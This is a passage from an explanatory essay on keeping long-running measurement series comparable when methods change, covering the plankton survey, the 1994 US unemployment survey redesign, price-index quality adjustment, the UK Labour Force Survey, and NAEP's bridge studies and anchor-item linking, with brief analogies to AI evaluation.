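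The British environment ministry, Defra (2022), is paying the association £3.76 million over ten years, until March 2032. This is about £376,000 a year, close to what Ralph Keeling had in 2013, but committed for much longer. The ministry needs the data to assess the health of British seas and to meet its obligations under an international agreement on the north-east Atlantic. Defra's *35434 Continuous Plankton Recorder* (2022) explains that the ministry awarded the contract without competition because the association owns the historical data and the rights to the equipment. Owning the old record thus helps the association win the money to continue it, but also leaves the ministry with only one possible supplier.

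The survey is also part of AtlantiS, a programme that Britain's Natural Environment Research Council is funding from 2024 to 2029. Even so, the survey's host, the Marine Biological Association, spent more than it received in four of the five financial years to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE MARINE BIOLOGICAL ASSOCIATION OF THE UNITED KINGDOM*. In October 2026 the CPR Survey announced another grant from the research council, to study a marine heatwave. Such grants pay for new research, while the Defra contract lists maintaining the core observations as its first objective.

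### Park Grass and its archive

John Lawes and Henry Gilbert started Park Grass at Rothamsted, Lawes's estate north of London, to find out which fertilisers increase the yield of hay. They divided about 2.8 hectares of old pasture into plots, gave each plot its own combination of fertilisers or none, and repeated the treatment year after year. Within a few years the plots had visibly different plants. More than 30 species now grow on the unfertilised plots, but only a few survive on the plots that ammonium fertiliser has made most acid.

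Rothamsted has never ploughed or resown the meadow, and staff still cut it for hay in June. Most fertiliser treatments have also stayed the same, but other practices have changed. Sheep grazed the regrowth until the 1870s, when staff began taking a second cut instead. In 1903 Rothamsted started spreading lime on half of most plots, and in 1965 it divided those plots into quarters. Three of the quarters receive whatever lime they need to reach set levels of acidity, and the fourth receives none. In 1990 staff stopped adding nitrogen to parts of two plots to see how the meadow would recover.

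Rothamsted changes the treatment on only part of a plot and continues the old treatment on the rest, so the overlap between the two never has to end. Each division leaves smaller areas to measure, which limits how many times a plot can be divided.

The yield measurements did not have this protection. Staff weighed the hay until 1960, when they began estimating yield from strips of freshly cut grass. Grass loses some dry matter while it dries in the field, so scientists have to adjust the figures before comparing yields from before and after that year.

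Rothamsted's archive holds more than 300,000 samples of plants, soils and fertilisers from Park Grass and its other experiments, the oldest from the 1840s. In 2002 Thorsten Warneke and colleagues measured plutonium in stored Park Grass hay. Staff had kept the hay for other purposes, and the type of mass spectrometer the team used did not exist when the grass was cut. The ratio of two forms of plutonium differs between the bombs that the United States tested in Nevada and the much larger hydrogen bombs it tested in the Pacific, so the team could show that fallout from the Nevada tests of 1952 and 1953 had reached England.

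The plankton survey has kept its silks since the late 1950s, and researchers have used these too to answer unexpected questions. The preservative alters DNA and makes it hard to recover, but the survey's biologists developed ways to read it. *A Global Plankton Diversity Monitoring Program* (2019) describes a study that identified *Vibrio*, a group of bacteria that includes the cause of cholera, in DNA from silks collected between 1958 and 2011. The study linked a rise in *Vibrio* infections to blooms of the bacteria at sea.

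Stored samples let scientists apply the same new method to old and new material, and preserved model weights would let evaluators do the same with AI models. But stored samples cannot provide evidence that the original method never collected. For example, even the best laboratory analysis of the plankton recorder's silks can reveal little about jellyfish.

### Adaptive monitoring

In 2009 the ecologists David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens proposed adaptive monitoring, a middle course between freezing a method and replacing it. They thought too many programmes collected data without a clear purpose. Under their proposal, scientists begin with a specific question and a model of how the ecosystem might work, then design measurements to fit both. After analysing the results, they may revise the question, the measurements or both, as long as they keep the core series intact. They must run a new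 technique alongside the old one until they know how the results differ.

A series can pass every such test and still deteriorate, because each comparison between old and new methods has its own error. If each change adds an independent error of about 2%, four changes add about 4%, since independent errors grow with the square root of their number. If all four errors are in the same direction, they add up to about 8%. Errors of this size could hide a slow trend or create an artificial one. The keepers of the plankton survey have tried to limit this risk by leaving sampling and analysis unchanged wherever possible, according to *The Continuous Plankton Recorder*, a history of the survey.

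Lindenmayer and Likens can reply that a method changes even when its operators try to keep it fixed. Ships speed up and suppliers stop making parts, and if nobody tests the effects, these changes cause an error of unknown size. This is a good argument for overlap runs, but a weaker one for changing a method that still works, because an optional change adds an error the operators could have avoided.

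Choosing measurements to suit a question also risks missing problems nobody has thought of. In 2010 Brendan Wintle and colleagues used an economic model to argue that some general monitoring can be worth paying for because it may reveal such problems. Hardy started the plankton survey to help herring fishermen, but its silks later provided a record of plastic in the ocean since the 1950s. If a committee had narrowed the survey to its best question in 1960, it might have thrown that record away.

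The operators of a new survey can choose methods more freely because they have no baseline to protect. Australia's version of the plankton survey washes animals off the silk to identify more of them, and it tows every three months in tropical waters, whereas the North Atlantic survey tows monthly. These choices can suit local seas, but they make the data somewhat less comparable with the older record.

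### Six-year grants for American field sites

The US National Science Foundation makes a similar compromise in its Long Term Ecological Research programme, which began in 1980 and supports field sites in forests, grasslands, lakes and coastal waters. Each site receives a six-year grant, with a review about halfway through. To renew the grant, scientists submit a new proposal that other scientists judge on its merits. A site with a weak proposal usually gets a short probation and a second chance before its funding ends.

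Every site has to study the same five subjects: plant growth, populations of organisms, the build-up of organic matter, the movement of nutrients, and disturbances such as fire. This gives the record some continuity when the research questions change from one grant to the next. Sites still have to compete for renewal, and they need to propose new ideas to keep funding their existing measurements. Coweeta in North Carolina, one of the first six sites, lost its place in the programme after about four decades, but the US Forest Service still measures streams there, as it has since the 1930s.

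For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by 57%, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead approved $8.75 billion in January, but did not guarantee that any particular site would be renewed. The foundation's money for 2027 is in the same draft spending bill as NOAA's.

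## Unemployment and price statistics

Governments measure unemployment and inflation by asking households about work and shops about prices every month. Households and shops can refuse to answer, and jobs and goods keep changing, so statisticians can't keep the same method for 90 years, as the keepers of the plankton survey have tried to do. They have to change their surveys while people are relying on the results. Before the United States switched to a redesigned unemployment survey in 1994, statisticians ran it alongside the old one for 18 months, but their first estimate of the difference between the two was still wrong.

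### The 1994 redesign of the US unemployment survey

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, in which the Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 households a month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Each household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four.

The questionnaire had hardly changed since 1967. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, describe how interviewers chose the opening question based on how the respondent looked. They asked anyone who seemed to be a homemaker whether she had spent most of last week "keeping house or something else", and they asked most other people about "working or something else". This probably led some women to leave out casual or part-time work. The word "layoff" had also changed meaning. The official definition covers people who expect their employer to call them back,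 but by the late 1980s most people used the word for losing a job permanently.

The new questionnaire dropped the opening question, asked directly about family businesses, and checked whether people on layoff expected to return. Interviewers read the questions from laptops, which also stored earlier answers. On the old paper form, only about a quarter of people who were unemployed two months running gave a length of unemployment in the second month that was roughly four weeks longer than in the first. The laptop instead added four or five weeks to the first answer.

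BLS also tightened some definitions. "Discouraged workers" are people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they won't find one. Under the new rules, BLS counted them only if they were also available for work and had looked within the past year, which halved the official count.

From July 1992 to December 1993, the Census Bureau tested the new method on a separate sample of 12,000 households a month, alongside the existing survey. In *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb compared the two surveys' averages for 1993 and found that the unemployment rate was half a percentage point higher in the parallel survey (0.45 points before rounding, according to BLS). In a labour force of almost 130 million, the change in method alone would have added roughly 600,000 people to the unemployment count.

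### Why the overlap run misled

In January 1994 the main survey switched to the new method, and the parallel survey switched to the old one for five months. The parallel survey still showed the higher unemployment rate, though it should have shown the lower one if the new method raised the rate.

Polivka and Miller concluded that something about the parallel survey itself had been raising the rate. Let m be the effect of the new method and s the effect of being in the parallel survey. The gap between the parallel survey and the main one was then

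before January 1994: s + m,

from January 1994: s − m.

The first estimate treated the whole early gap as m. When both gaps are known, s is half their sum and m is half their difference. Polivka and Miller used a fuller version of this model, which allows for sampling error, and estimated s at 0.41 points and m at 0.079. Those values imply gaps of about 0.49 points before the swap and 0.33 after it. The standard error of m was 0.076, so the new method may have had no effect on the overall rate.

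One plausible explanation, which supervisors offered in focus groups, is that interviewers on the main survey had more households to cover and so had less time to pursue those that did not respond at first. If unemployed people are harder to reach, the extra effort in the parallel survey would have found more of them. The data can't separate this explanation from two others: the samples had different designs, and people may behave differently when they know they are part of an experiment.

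The swap isolates m only if each method worked the same way in both surveys. The old paper form may not have, because only 26% of the field interviewers who used it in the parallel survey in 1994 had used it in the main survey, and most of the others were new. However, a separate analysis based on payroll figures and unemployment insurance claims also put the effect at about 0.08 points.

The same error could easily occur in AI testing. If one team runs the old version of a test and another team runs the new one, the difference in scores includes any difference between the teams. Having the teams swap versions halfway through would reveal any difference between them.

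In the 1980s, BLS put off some of these changes because it couldn't afford a large overlap sample. In the 1990s, it lacked the funds to put the old questionnaire on laptops, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the switch to computers.

The small effect on the overall rate also conceals large effects on other figures:

| Measure | 1993 average | Effect of the new method |
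|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, all | 6.8% | +0.08 points |
| Unemployment rate, men 65 and over | 3.2% | +1.93 points |
| Share of women with a job | 54.1% | +0.84 points |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for 15 weeks or more | 34.9% | +5.58 points |
| Share of workers who are part time for economic reasons | 5.3% | −1.00 point |

The change for women amounts to about 750,000 extra workers. BLS did not revise the published history, so a researcher who ignores the redesign will find a sudden rise in long-term unemployment in January 1994. Polivka and Miller published correction factors for dozens of affected series. BLS has attached a note to the article by Cohany and colleagues, warning that some of its first estimates were inaccurate.

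### Replacing goods that vanish from the shops

A consumer price index tracks what people pay for a fixed set of goods and services. Price collectors return to the same shops for the same items, but the items often disappear. In 1995, about 4% of US price quotations each month involved a replacement item, or about 30% over a year, according to the National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002).

When an item is no longer available, the collector picks the closest substitute in the shop and a BLS analyst decides how to treat it. BLS's *Consumer Price Index Calculation* gives the analyst three options: treat the two items as the same, adjust for the difference in quality, or set the new item's price aside for a month and assume the old item's price would have moved in line with similar goods.

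If both items were on sale in the same month, statisticians can join their prices by *chaining*, which means multiplying successive price changes together. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change* gives an example:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25 | 28 | gone |
| New model | – | 30 | 35 |

The old model's price rose by a factor of 28/25 = 1.12 from January to February, and the new model's by 35/30 = 1.167 from February to March. Multiplying the two gives 1.307, an increase of 30.7%. Comparing the new model's 35 directly with the old model's 25 would give 40%. The multiplication leaves out the February gap between 28 and 30, on the assumption that the gap exactly reflects how much better the new model is. February serves as a one-month overlap run because both models have a price that month.

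Collectors often have no February price for the new model, because nobody knew they would need it. One shortcut is to assume that the new model already cost 35 in February. The whole increase from 28 to 35 then counts as better quality, and measured inflation from January to March falls to 12%. The IMF tells statisticians never to do this. The shortcut biases the index downwards when prices are rising, and a computer can apply it automatically without anyone noticing.

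A genuine overlap can also mislead, because shops often sell off old models cheaply. Suppose the old model had cost only 20 in February. The chain becomes 20/25 × 35/30 = 0.933, a fall of 6.7%, although shoppers who used to pay 25 must now pay 35. The old model is never sold at its normal price again, so nothing later in the chain corrects the error. The IMF therefore advises price collectors to switch to a replacement before an item reaches the end of its life.

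Statisticians can also estimate the difference in quality directly. This is simple when only the package size changes. If a half-kilogram bag of flour at 1.50 is replaced by a 0.75-kilogram bag at 2.25, the price per kilogram is still 3. For televisions and clothing, BLS uses *hedonic* adjustment, which estimates statistically how much each feature adds to the price. If a larger screen adds 40 dollars and the new television costs 50 dollars more than the old one, the index records an increase of 10 dollars.

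Hedonic adjustment can raise measured inflation as well as lower it. *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* (Matsumoto and Stockburger, 2025) describes critics' common belief that it always lowers inflation as a misconception. In the television example, treating the new set as a separate product would have missed the 10-dollar increase. Matsumoto and Stockburger cite a study of 21 years of adjustments that put the total effect of quality adjustment, excluding housing, at −0.04 percentage points a year. They also warn that adjusting with a badly specified statistical model can be worse than not adjusting.

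Statisticians periodically replace the whole basket because people's spending habits change. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends doing so at least every five years and pricing both baskets through an overlap year. If the old index averages 125 in that year and the new one is set to 100, statisticians multiply later values of the new index by 1.25. A value of 104 on the new index then continues the old series at 130.

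Chained indexes can suffer from *chain drift*, a failure to return to their starting value when prices and purchases return to their starting levels. The drift can be severe with detailed sales data from shop tills. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2023) note that chained indexes built from such data often show unrealistic price changes. BLS publishes a chained index alongside its main one, and *“Chain drift” in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2021) found only a small amount of drift in it between 1999 and 2017.

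### Two price histories for the same years

When BLS improves its methods, it leaves the official index for earlier years as it was. Since 1999 it has also published a research series that estimates what inflation since 1978 would have been under current methods.

From December 1977 to December 1998, the official index rose by 163.9% and the research series by 141.2%, according to BLS's *Consumer Price Index Research Series Using Current Methods* (1999). A $100 payment linked to the official index would have grown to $263.90, 9% more than the $241.20 it would have reached under the research series.

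Most of the difference arose before 1983, while house prices and mortgage interest still fed directly into the index. In 1983 BLS began to measure homeowners' costs by the rent their homes would fetch. BLS's *Percent change in the Consumer Price Index (CPI-U) minus the percent change* lists the gap for each year. In 1979, inflation was 13.3% in the official index and 10.7% in the research series. In 1982 the official figure was the lower one, at 3.8% against 5.0%. A politician or historian can therefore make inflation in that period look better or worse by choosing a series.

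The research series is less thorough than NOAA's recalculation of its carbon dioxide record because BLS did not go back to the individual prices. For televisions, for example, it estimated how much hedonic adjustment would have changed the index and applied that estimate to the old index. Most such estimates come from short studies whose results BLS applied to many years. BLS could not apply some changes, such as a new way of pricing hospital services, to earlier years. According to BLS's *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage*, the main users are researchers, and the Census Bureau uses the series to adjust some of its income figures for the cost of living.

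BLS has a practical reason to keep the official history fixed. Employers, landlords and divorced couples write the index into their agreements and need a number that won't change after the money has been paid. BLS's *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation* advises against using seasonally adjusted figures in contracts, partly because BLS may revise them for up to five years. AI evaluators could keep two sets of results for a similar reason. A developer may have decided to release a model based on a published score, so that score should stay on record beside any recalculated one.

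### Britain's Labour Force Survey

A survey's results can become less comparable over time even if the questions stay the same. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) relies on the Labour Force Survey for its unemployment rate, and far fewer households answered it during the pandemic. The response rate reached a low of 17.4% in 2023, according to Civil Service World's *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing*. ONS suspended the survey's estimates that October and resumed them in February 2024.

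Low response distorts the result if some kinds of people are more likely to answer than others. Suppose that 5% of the labour force is unemployed, and that 18% of people with jobs answer the survey but only 15% of those without. Measured unemployment will be 4.2%. If ONS then persuades both groups to answer equally often, measured unemployment will rise to 5% even though actual unemployment hasn't changed. Statisticians correct for known differences, such as age, but they can't easily correct for differences in employment, because that is what they are trying to measure.

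Response to the survey has recovered almost to its pre-pandemic level, according to a summary of an ONS letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from James Benford* (2026). The recovery seems to have caused a distortion of this kind. In October 2026 the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. According to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026), ONS said that improvements to the survey had probably raised its estimates of job growth for a time.

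ONS is now using payroll tax records, linked to the survey, to find out whether employees were more or less likely to respond and how the estimates would change if it allowed for any difference (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026, *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*). The work is at an early stage. Payroll records are a valuable outside check because employers file them whether or not anyone answers a survey, but they don't cover the self-employed or show who is looking for work.

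ONS has also been preparing a successor, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people mainly complete online. ONS says it has run the two surveys in parallel since February 2022. It had planned to switch in November 2026, but in April it postponed the change to 2027, citing limited resources and difficulty connecting its systems. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) reports that a formal assessment in July confirmed the new survey wasn't ready. ONS will decide in July 2027 whether to go ahead, and the most likely date for the switch is November 2027, according to Allwork.Space's *U.K. delays labor market survey overhaul to 2027* (2026).

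By then the overlap will have lasted five years and nine months, more than three times as long as the American one. But response to the old survey collapsed and recovered during the overlap, while ONS was still redesigning the new one, which makes the extra length less useful. The difference between the two surveys in 2023 may be a poor guide to the difference in 2027. *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), asks ONS to publish an analysis comparing the new estimates with the old. According to OSR, ONS had fully met four of the twelve recommendations OSR made in 2025 and partially met the rest.

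Meanwhile, ministers and the Bank of England must use doubtful figures to make decisions. In November 2026 the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6% while the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose. The Labour MP Chris Curtis (2026), in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed*, points out that the government is blamed in some months and credited in others for changes that may not have happened.

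### Protecting the figures from governments

Governments fund these statistics and voters judge governments by them, so statisticians need protection from the governments that fund them. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014, but governments face no penalty for ignoring them. Under the principles, statistical agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds and publish them along with their sources, and they may comment when someone misuses their figures.

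BLS and ONS publish their release calendars well in advance, so a government can't quietly hold back a bad figure until after an election. Some countries also protect their statisticians by law. Under a 2007 act, Britain's statistical authority answers to Parliament instead of a minister, and its regulatory arm publishes criticism of ONS, such as its reports on the labour survey. The US commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but the law allows the president to end it early.

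Indexation gives the public its own reason to care about the continuity of price statistics. In the United States, Social Security payments, federal and military pensions and income tax brackets all follow the consumer price index, as Stewart and Reed (1999) explain in *CPI research series using current methods, 1978-98*. If the index stopped or became unreliable, it would cause trouble for pensioners, taxpayers and anyone with a contract tied to it. Indexation also gives people a financial interest in how the index is calculated. In 1996 a commission reporting to the Senate Finance Committee estimated that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. Correcting such an error saves the government money and leaves pensioners with less, so each side has reason to check the other's arguments.

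These protections were severely tested in 2025. On 1 August, BLS reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by 258,000 in total. Such revisions are routine, because many employers send in their figures late. President Trump claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

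The report came out on time, as the release calendar required, but neither the UN principles nor American law could keep McEntarfer in office. Her removal had no obvious effect on the figures. Five weeks later, under an acting commissioner, BLS reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June from a gain to a loss. Trump's first choice as successor was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, the BLS economist who wrote the paper on price indexes with Stockburger. The longer-term danger is political pressure on decisions about methods and staff, which would be harder to spot than pressure on a single month's figures.

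A lapse in funding damaged the record more visibly. The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and most BLS work stopped. The agency recalled some staff to publish the September price index because the Social Security Administration needed it to set the next year's payments. No benefit depended on the October figures in the same way, and BLS never published a full price index for that month.

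The gap affected later months too, especially through rents. BLS checks each rented home in its sample every six months and converts the six-month change into a monthly one. For the homes due in October, it carried forward the rents from April, as if they had not changed. If rents were rising by 0.25% a month, this made the rent index 0.25% too low. When collectors returned in April 2026, they would record a full year of increases. BLS would convert these as if they had taken six months, giving a monthly rise of about 0.5% and bringing the index back to the right level. Between October and April, however, annual inflation looked slightly lower than it was.

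BLS could still collect the October 2025 job numbers from employers because they keep payroll records. Households don't record whether they were looking for work in a given week, and BLS did not try to survey them afterwards. That October is the first month without an official US unemployment rate since the monthly series began in 1948.

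## The US national school assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. Of the long-running statistical programmes, it is the most like an AI benchmark, because it measures ability by asking questions. A student who has already seen a question may answer it correctly without being any better at mathematics. Unemployment surveys don't have this problem, because knowing the questions doesn't change whether someone has a job.

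NAEP reports results for groups, such as a state's eighth-graders, and never for individual students. A student answers only two or three of a subject's eight or more blocks of questions. In 1996 NAEP used more than 60 different booklets at each grade, according to the National Academies' *Environment for Embedding*. Statisticians combine the answers to estimate how each group would have done on all the questions, and usually report the results on a scale from 0 to 500.

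NAEP's founders planned to publish questions with the percentage of students who answered each one correctly, rather like an opinion poll, instead of reporting scores (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Readers couldn't make sense of hundreds of percentages, and NAEP could never reuse a question it had published. It released about half of the first mathematics questions after the 1972–73 test and about a third of the next set after 1977–78, so the stock of secret questions from the early years kept shrinking.

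In 1983 a new contractor, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), took over the assessment and put each subject on a single scale, so that it could replace questions and still compare scores across years. The method relied on the assumption that a question is equally hard wherever it appears in a booklet. That assumption failed in 1986, the second time ETS ran the reading test.

### The reading scores of 1986

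The 1986 results showed 17-year-olds reading much worse than in 1984. Nine-year-olds' scores had also fallen, while 13-year-olds' had risen slightly. NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall on their own tests, so NAEP held back the results.

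ETS looked for a mistake and ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). Investigators also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day when students were taking the test, but it didn't explain the anomaly either. The remaining possible explanation was a number of small changes to the test itself. Beaton and colleagues could not estimate the effect of these changes from the existing data, because nobody had given the old and new versions to comparable students in the same year.

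Some of these changes were deliberate. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups and a single testing period for all ages in place of three. Reading questions also appeared at different points in the booklets, some of which now mixed reading with other subjects. A panel appointed by the Education Department and led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University found that students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more questions about their backgrounds, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988).

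Moving a test by three weeks can change scores, because children learn during the school year. The National Academies later estimated that moving the fourth-grade reading test by three months could change a state's average by up to 16 points. At that rate, a 22-day shift would account for about 4 points. The shift would explain less of the drop among 17-year-olds, whose reading improves more slowly.

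Haertel's panel also suspected the 1984 scores had been too high. School reforms in 1983 may have led more weak students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading specialist on the panel, thought the decline was real. She argued that schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to sound out words, and that weaker readers had suffered. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to produce such a steep fall in two years.

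NAEP tested these explanations in 1988 by giving the 1984 version of the test to one random sample of students and the 1986 version to another. Random selection made the groups equally able apart from chance, so the difference between their average scores measured how much harder one version was. NAEP could then subtract that difference from the fall between 1984 and 1986, assuming the difference had not changed by 1988. Random selection also kept the two samples from differing in more than the test version, the kind of problem that misled the labour statisticians in 1994, when their samples differed in more than the questionnaire.

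Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that the fall probably came mostly from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that reading had declined slightly at all three ages, which gave Chall some support. But reading had recovered by 1988, which is hard to explain by a lasting change in teaching. The researchers didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its published trend.

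Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick summed up their advice as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. By then, ETS's new contract required it to field-test any design change first. Lapointe accepted that this would slow NAEP down.

### A frozen test beside one that changes

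If NAEP had followed Beaton and Zwick's rule in all its tests, it could not have kept up with what schools teach. So it applies the rule strictly to a separate long-term trend test and lets its main test change. ETS had been giving the old test in the old way to small samples of students since 1984, and Kolen writes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that NAEP fully separated the two programmes after the 1986 anomaly.

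The trend test kept the same booklets and procedures, down to the tape recordings that paced students through mathematics questions. It tests students aged 9, 13 and 17, while the main test is given in grades 4, 8 and 12 and has far more questions that require a written answer. In the early 1990s NAEP changed the main reading and mathematics tests so much that it had to start new series for them. Only the trend test allows a comparison of today's scores with those of the early 1970s.

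The two tests can produce different results for the same comparison. Kolen compared boys' and girls' science scores from 1996, using half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles as the measure of spread on each test. The median boy led the median girl by 34% of that spread among 13-year-olds on the trend test, but by only 13% among eighth-graders on the main test. Kolen thinks the trend test's greater use of multiple-choice questions may partly explain the difference. A trend on either test therefore describes performance on a particular kind of test, and the frozen trend test measures the skills that experts considered important around 1980.

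A question can become easier even if NAEP never changes it. Kolen cites a question about acid rain that NAEP asked four times between 1978 and 1988. More students got it right in later years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they knew more science. In 2004 the Governing Board, which sets NAEP's policy, suspended the science trend test, mainly because so many of its questions were out of date.

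The reading and mathematics trend tests also changed that year. NAEP had to offer help to students with disabilities, and at the same time it dropped the tape recordings and removed "I don't know" from the multiple-choice answers. It gave the old and new versions to separate samples, found that the results differed by only a few points, and continued the series.

More than 30,000 students took the trend test between October 2024 and March 2025. Many of the questions were the same as in the 1970s, and students still answered on paper. *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that nine-year-olds had improved in both subjects, while the results for 13-year-olds were less encouraging.

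### Bridge studies and the move to digital devices

NAEP calls an overlap run a *bridge study*, and usually tests a smaller sample under the old procedures than under the new ones. If the results hardly differ, NAEP continues the series without a correction. If they differ by an amount NAEP can estimate, it corrects for the difference when converting raw results to published scores. If the content has changed too much for either approach, NAEP starts a new series, as it did for twelfth-grade mathematics in 2005.

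In 2017 the main NAEP reading and mathematics tests moved from paper to digital devices. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, linked the digital tests to earlier paper tests in two steps. It first linked the 2017 paper test to earlier paper tests through questions they had in common. It then linked the 2017 paper test to the digital test using the results of random samples of students from the same schools, who had taken one version or the other.

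The second step works by matching the two distributions. If the paper group has average m₁ and standard deviation s₁ (a measure of how widely scores spread), and the digital group has average m₂ and standard deviation s₂, then a digital score x becomes

m₁ + (s₁ / s₂)(x − m₂)

on the paper scale. Suppose the paper group averages 240 with a standard deviation of 30, and the digital group averages 236 with a standard deviation of 32. A digital score of 252 is 16 points above its group's average. Multiplying 16 by 30/32 gives 15, so the score becomes 255 on the paper scale.

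As with AI tests, a correction that is right on average can be wrong for particular groups. For example, students without a computer at home may lose more points than others on a digital test. To find out, NAEP would have to compare paper and digital results within each group.

NAEP links through random samples of students whenever it can, because the 1986 anomaly showed that the same question may be easier or harder in a different booklet. NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) explains that, for the same reason, NAEP keeps questions together in fixed blocks and measures change with identical booklets and timings.

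The main test changed devices again in 2026, and students took it early in the year. In May, the National Assessment Governing Board's *General Session Minutes and Committee Reports* (2026) recorded that scoring was nearly complete and that analysis of the bridge studies would begin soon. The board expects to publish the reading and mathematics results in early 2027.

### Linking two tests through anchor items

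Random samples can link two versions of a test given in the same year, but not tests given ten years apart, because the two groups of students may differ in ability. To link results across years, NAEP needs anchor items that appear in both editions, together with item response theory.

The theory's two-parameter model gives the probability that a student answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

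where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker students. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If a is 1, a student one unit more able has a 73% chance. If a is 2, that student has an 88% chance.

The model lets statisticians compare students who answered different questions. If a is 1 for every question, a student who gets six out of ten right on questions of difficulty 1 has an estimated ability of about 1.4. A student who gets eight out of ten right on questions of difficulty −1 has an estimated ability of about 0.4. For multiple-choice questions, NAEP adds a third parameter to account for lucky guesses.

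The scale has no natural zero. The probability of a correct answer depends on θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Statisticians commonly set zero at the average ability of the students tested. If they analyse two editions separately, each edition gets its own zero, and an ability of 0.2 in one year can't be compared directly with 0.2 in another.

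Anchor items show how far apart the two zeros are. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 on the new one. The questions are the same, but they look half a unit easier because the new students, whose average is now zero, are half a unit more able. Adding 0.5 converts the new scale to the old, so a new score of 0.2 becomes 0.7. In general,

shift = average old difficulty − average new difficulty.

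This simple version assumes that a unit is the same size on both scales. If it isn't, statisticians also have to stretch or shrink one of the scales.

Now suppose that the third anchor leaked before the new test. Many students know the answer, and its difficulty comes out at −1.0 instead of 0.5:

| Anchor item | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Shift | New difficulty with leak | Shift with leak |
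|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The shift is now 1.0, so the new score of 0.2 becomes 1.2 instead of 0.7. The false gain of 0.5 would raise a student's chance of answering a typical question correctly from 50% to 62%. Because the same shift applies to everyone who took the new test, even students who never saw the leaked question receive this gain.

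Using more anchors makes this error smaller. With 30 anchors, the same leak would add only 0.05. Statisticians can also check each anchor separately. In the table, the third anchor implies a shift of 2.0 and the others 0.5, so the third needs investigating. NAEP made a similar check in 1994, when 3 of the 195 questions in its reading trend test seemed to work differently than before. It treated them as new questions and estimated their difficulty again.

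Comparing anchors with one another works only if most of them are sound. If two of the three had leaked, the one that hadn't would look like the outlier. If all three had leaked and become easier by the same amount, they would agree, and the analysis would show the effect of the leak as a large gain in ability.

Anchor items can distort results even when they haven't leaked. Florida's third-grade reading results rose sharply in 2006 and then dropped. Buros, a testing centre, investigated and thought the most likely cause was how the state had used its anchor items in 2006.

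### Kentucky's state test and NAEP

When the anchors may be compromised, the best evidence comes from a different test that nobody has prepared for. Such a comparison was possible in Kentucky in the 1990s. The state's own test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), determined rewards and sanctions for schools, and teachers could earn money if results improved (Education Week, 1998). Samples of Kentucky students also took NAEP, which had no consequences for them or their teachers.

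In RAND's 1998 report *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared gains on Kentucky's state test with gains on NAEP. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation. A gain that large would move an average student ahead of about 77% of the students from two years earlier. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP didn't improve at all. Their NAEP mathematics scores rose somewhat between 1992 and 1996, but the gain on the state test was roughly four times as large.

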